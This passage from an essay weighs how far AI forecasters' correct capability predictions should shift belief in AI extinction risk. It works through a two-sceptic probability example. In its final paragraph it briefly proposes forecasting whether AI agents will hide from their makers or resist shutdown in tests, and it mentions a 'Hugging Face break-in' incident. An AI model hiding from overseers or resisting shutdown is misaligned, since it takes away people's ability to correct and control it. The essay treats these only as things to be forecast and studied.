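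Matthews also cites forecasts that anyone can check. He says Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of this community, predicted the AI developments of 2025 very accurately, though they underestimated the companies' revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Many people thought that projection was wild, but Matthews expects the actual total to be $650 to $700 billion, which would make it a fifth to a quarter too low.

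These are real successes, and someone who dismissed this group in 2015 should now listen to it on AI progress. But Matthews chose his examples after the fact. He remembers the attendees who became important and names the forecasters who did well. He concedes that the same style of reasoning failed badly for the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists. In the survey of 421 people in which Cotra came third, those who expected very powerful AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. That comparison included everyone who took part, so it is better evidence about the group than the records of two of its best members. Matthews also works for Coefficient Giving, which has long supported work on AI safety, though there are easier ways to help an employer than publicly admitting a mistake.

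Matthews credits these people with being open to the idea that AI would improve quickly and change society. He notes that they disagreed then, and still disagree, about how dangerous it is. He doesn't go from "they were right about AI" to "they are right that it will kill us."

### Two separate accounts

It helps to judge each forecaster's predictions about how capable AI will become separately from their predictions about what it will do to people. Cotra and Aschenbrenner deserve credit for their predictions about capabilities, as does Yudkowsky, by one bit of evidence. Nobody has credit for foreseeing extinction, because it hasn't happened. Yudkowsky's prediction that nanotechnology would threaten everyone by 2010 counts against his record on harm, though it is old and he gave no probability.

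Correct predictions from the first account are somewhat relevant to the second but, like the early steps of *AI 2027*, they don't show what would happen after somebody built a superintelligence.

The same rule applies to sceptics. Zitron's failed predictions of stagnation are a good reason to ignore his next one, but they are not evidence that AI will kill anyone, or a reason to doubt a sceptic who expected rapid progress all along.

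The effect of AI progress on a sceptic's estimate of extinction depends on how the sceptic arrived at it, as with the superforecasters' low estimate. Suppose two sceptics both put the risk at 1%. Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will build superintelligence this century, and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone if they did. Ben puts those chances at 80% and 1.25%. If progress convinces them both that superintelligence is certain, Anna has to raise her estimate to 10%, while Ben raises his only to 1.25%. Anna can't keep her 1% by adopting Ben's view that superintelligence is very unlikely to kill everyone, unless she has learned something new about what it would do.

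Forecasters can start filling the second account before the end of the century by putting probabilities on how AI agents will behave, such as whether they will hide from their makers or resist shutdown in a specified test. Anyone on either side who wants credit for foreseeing the next incident like the Hugging Face break-in can write down a probability, a date and the name of a judge now.
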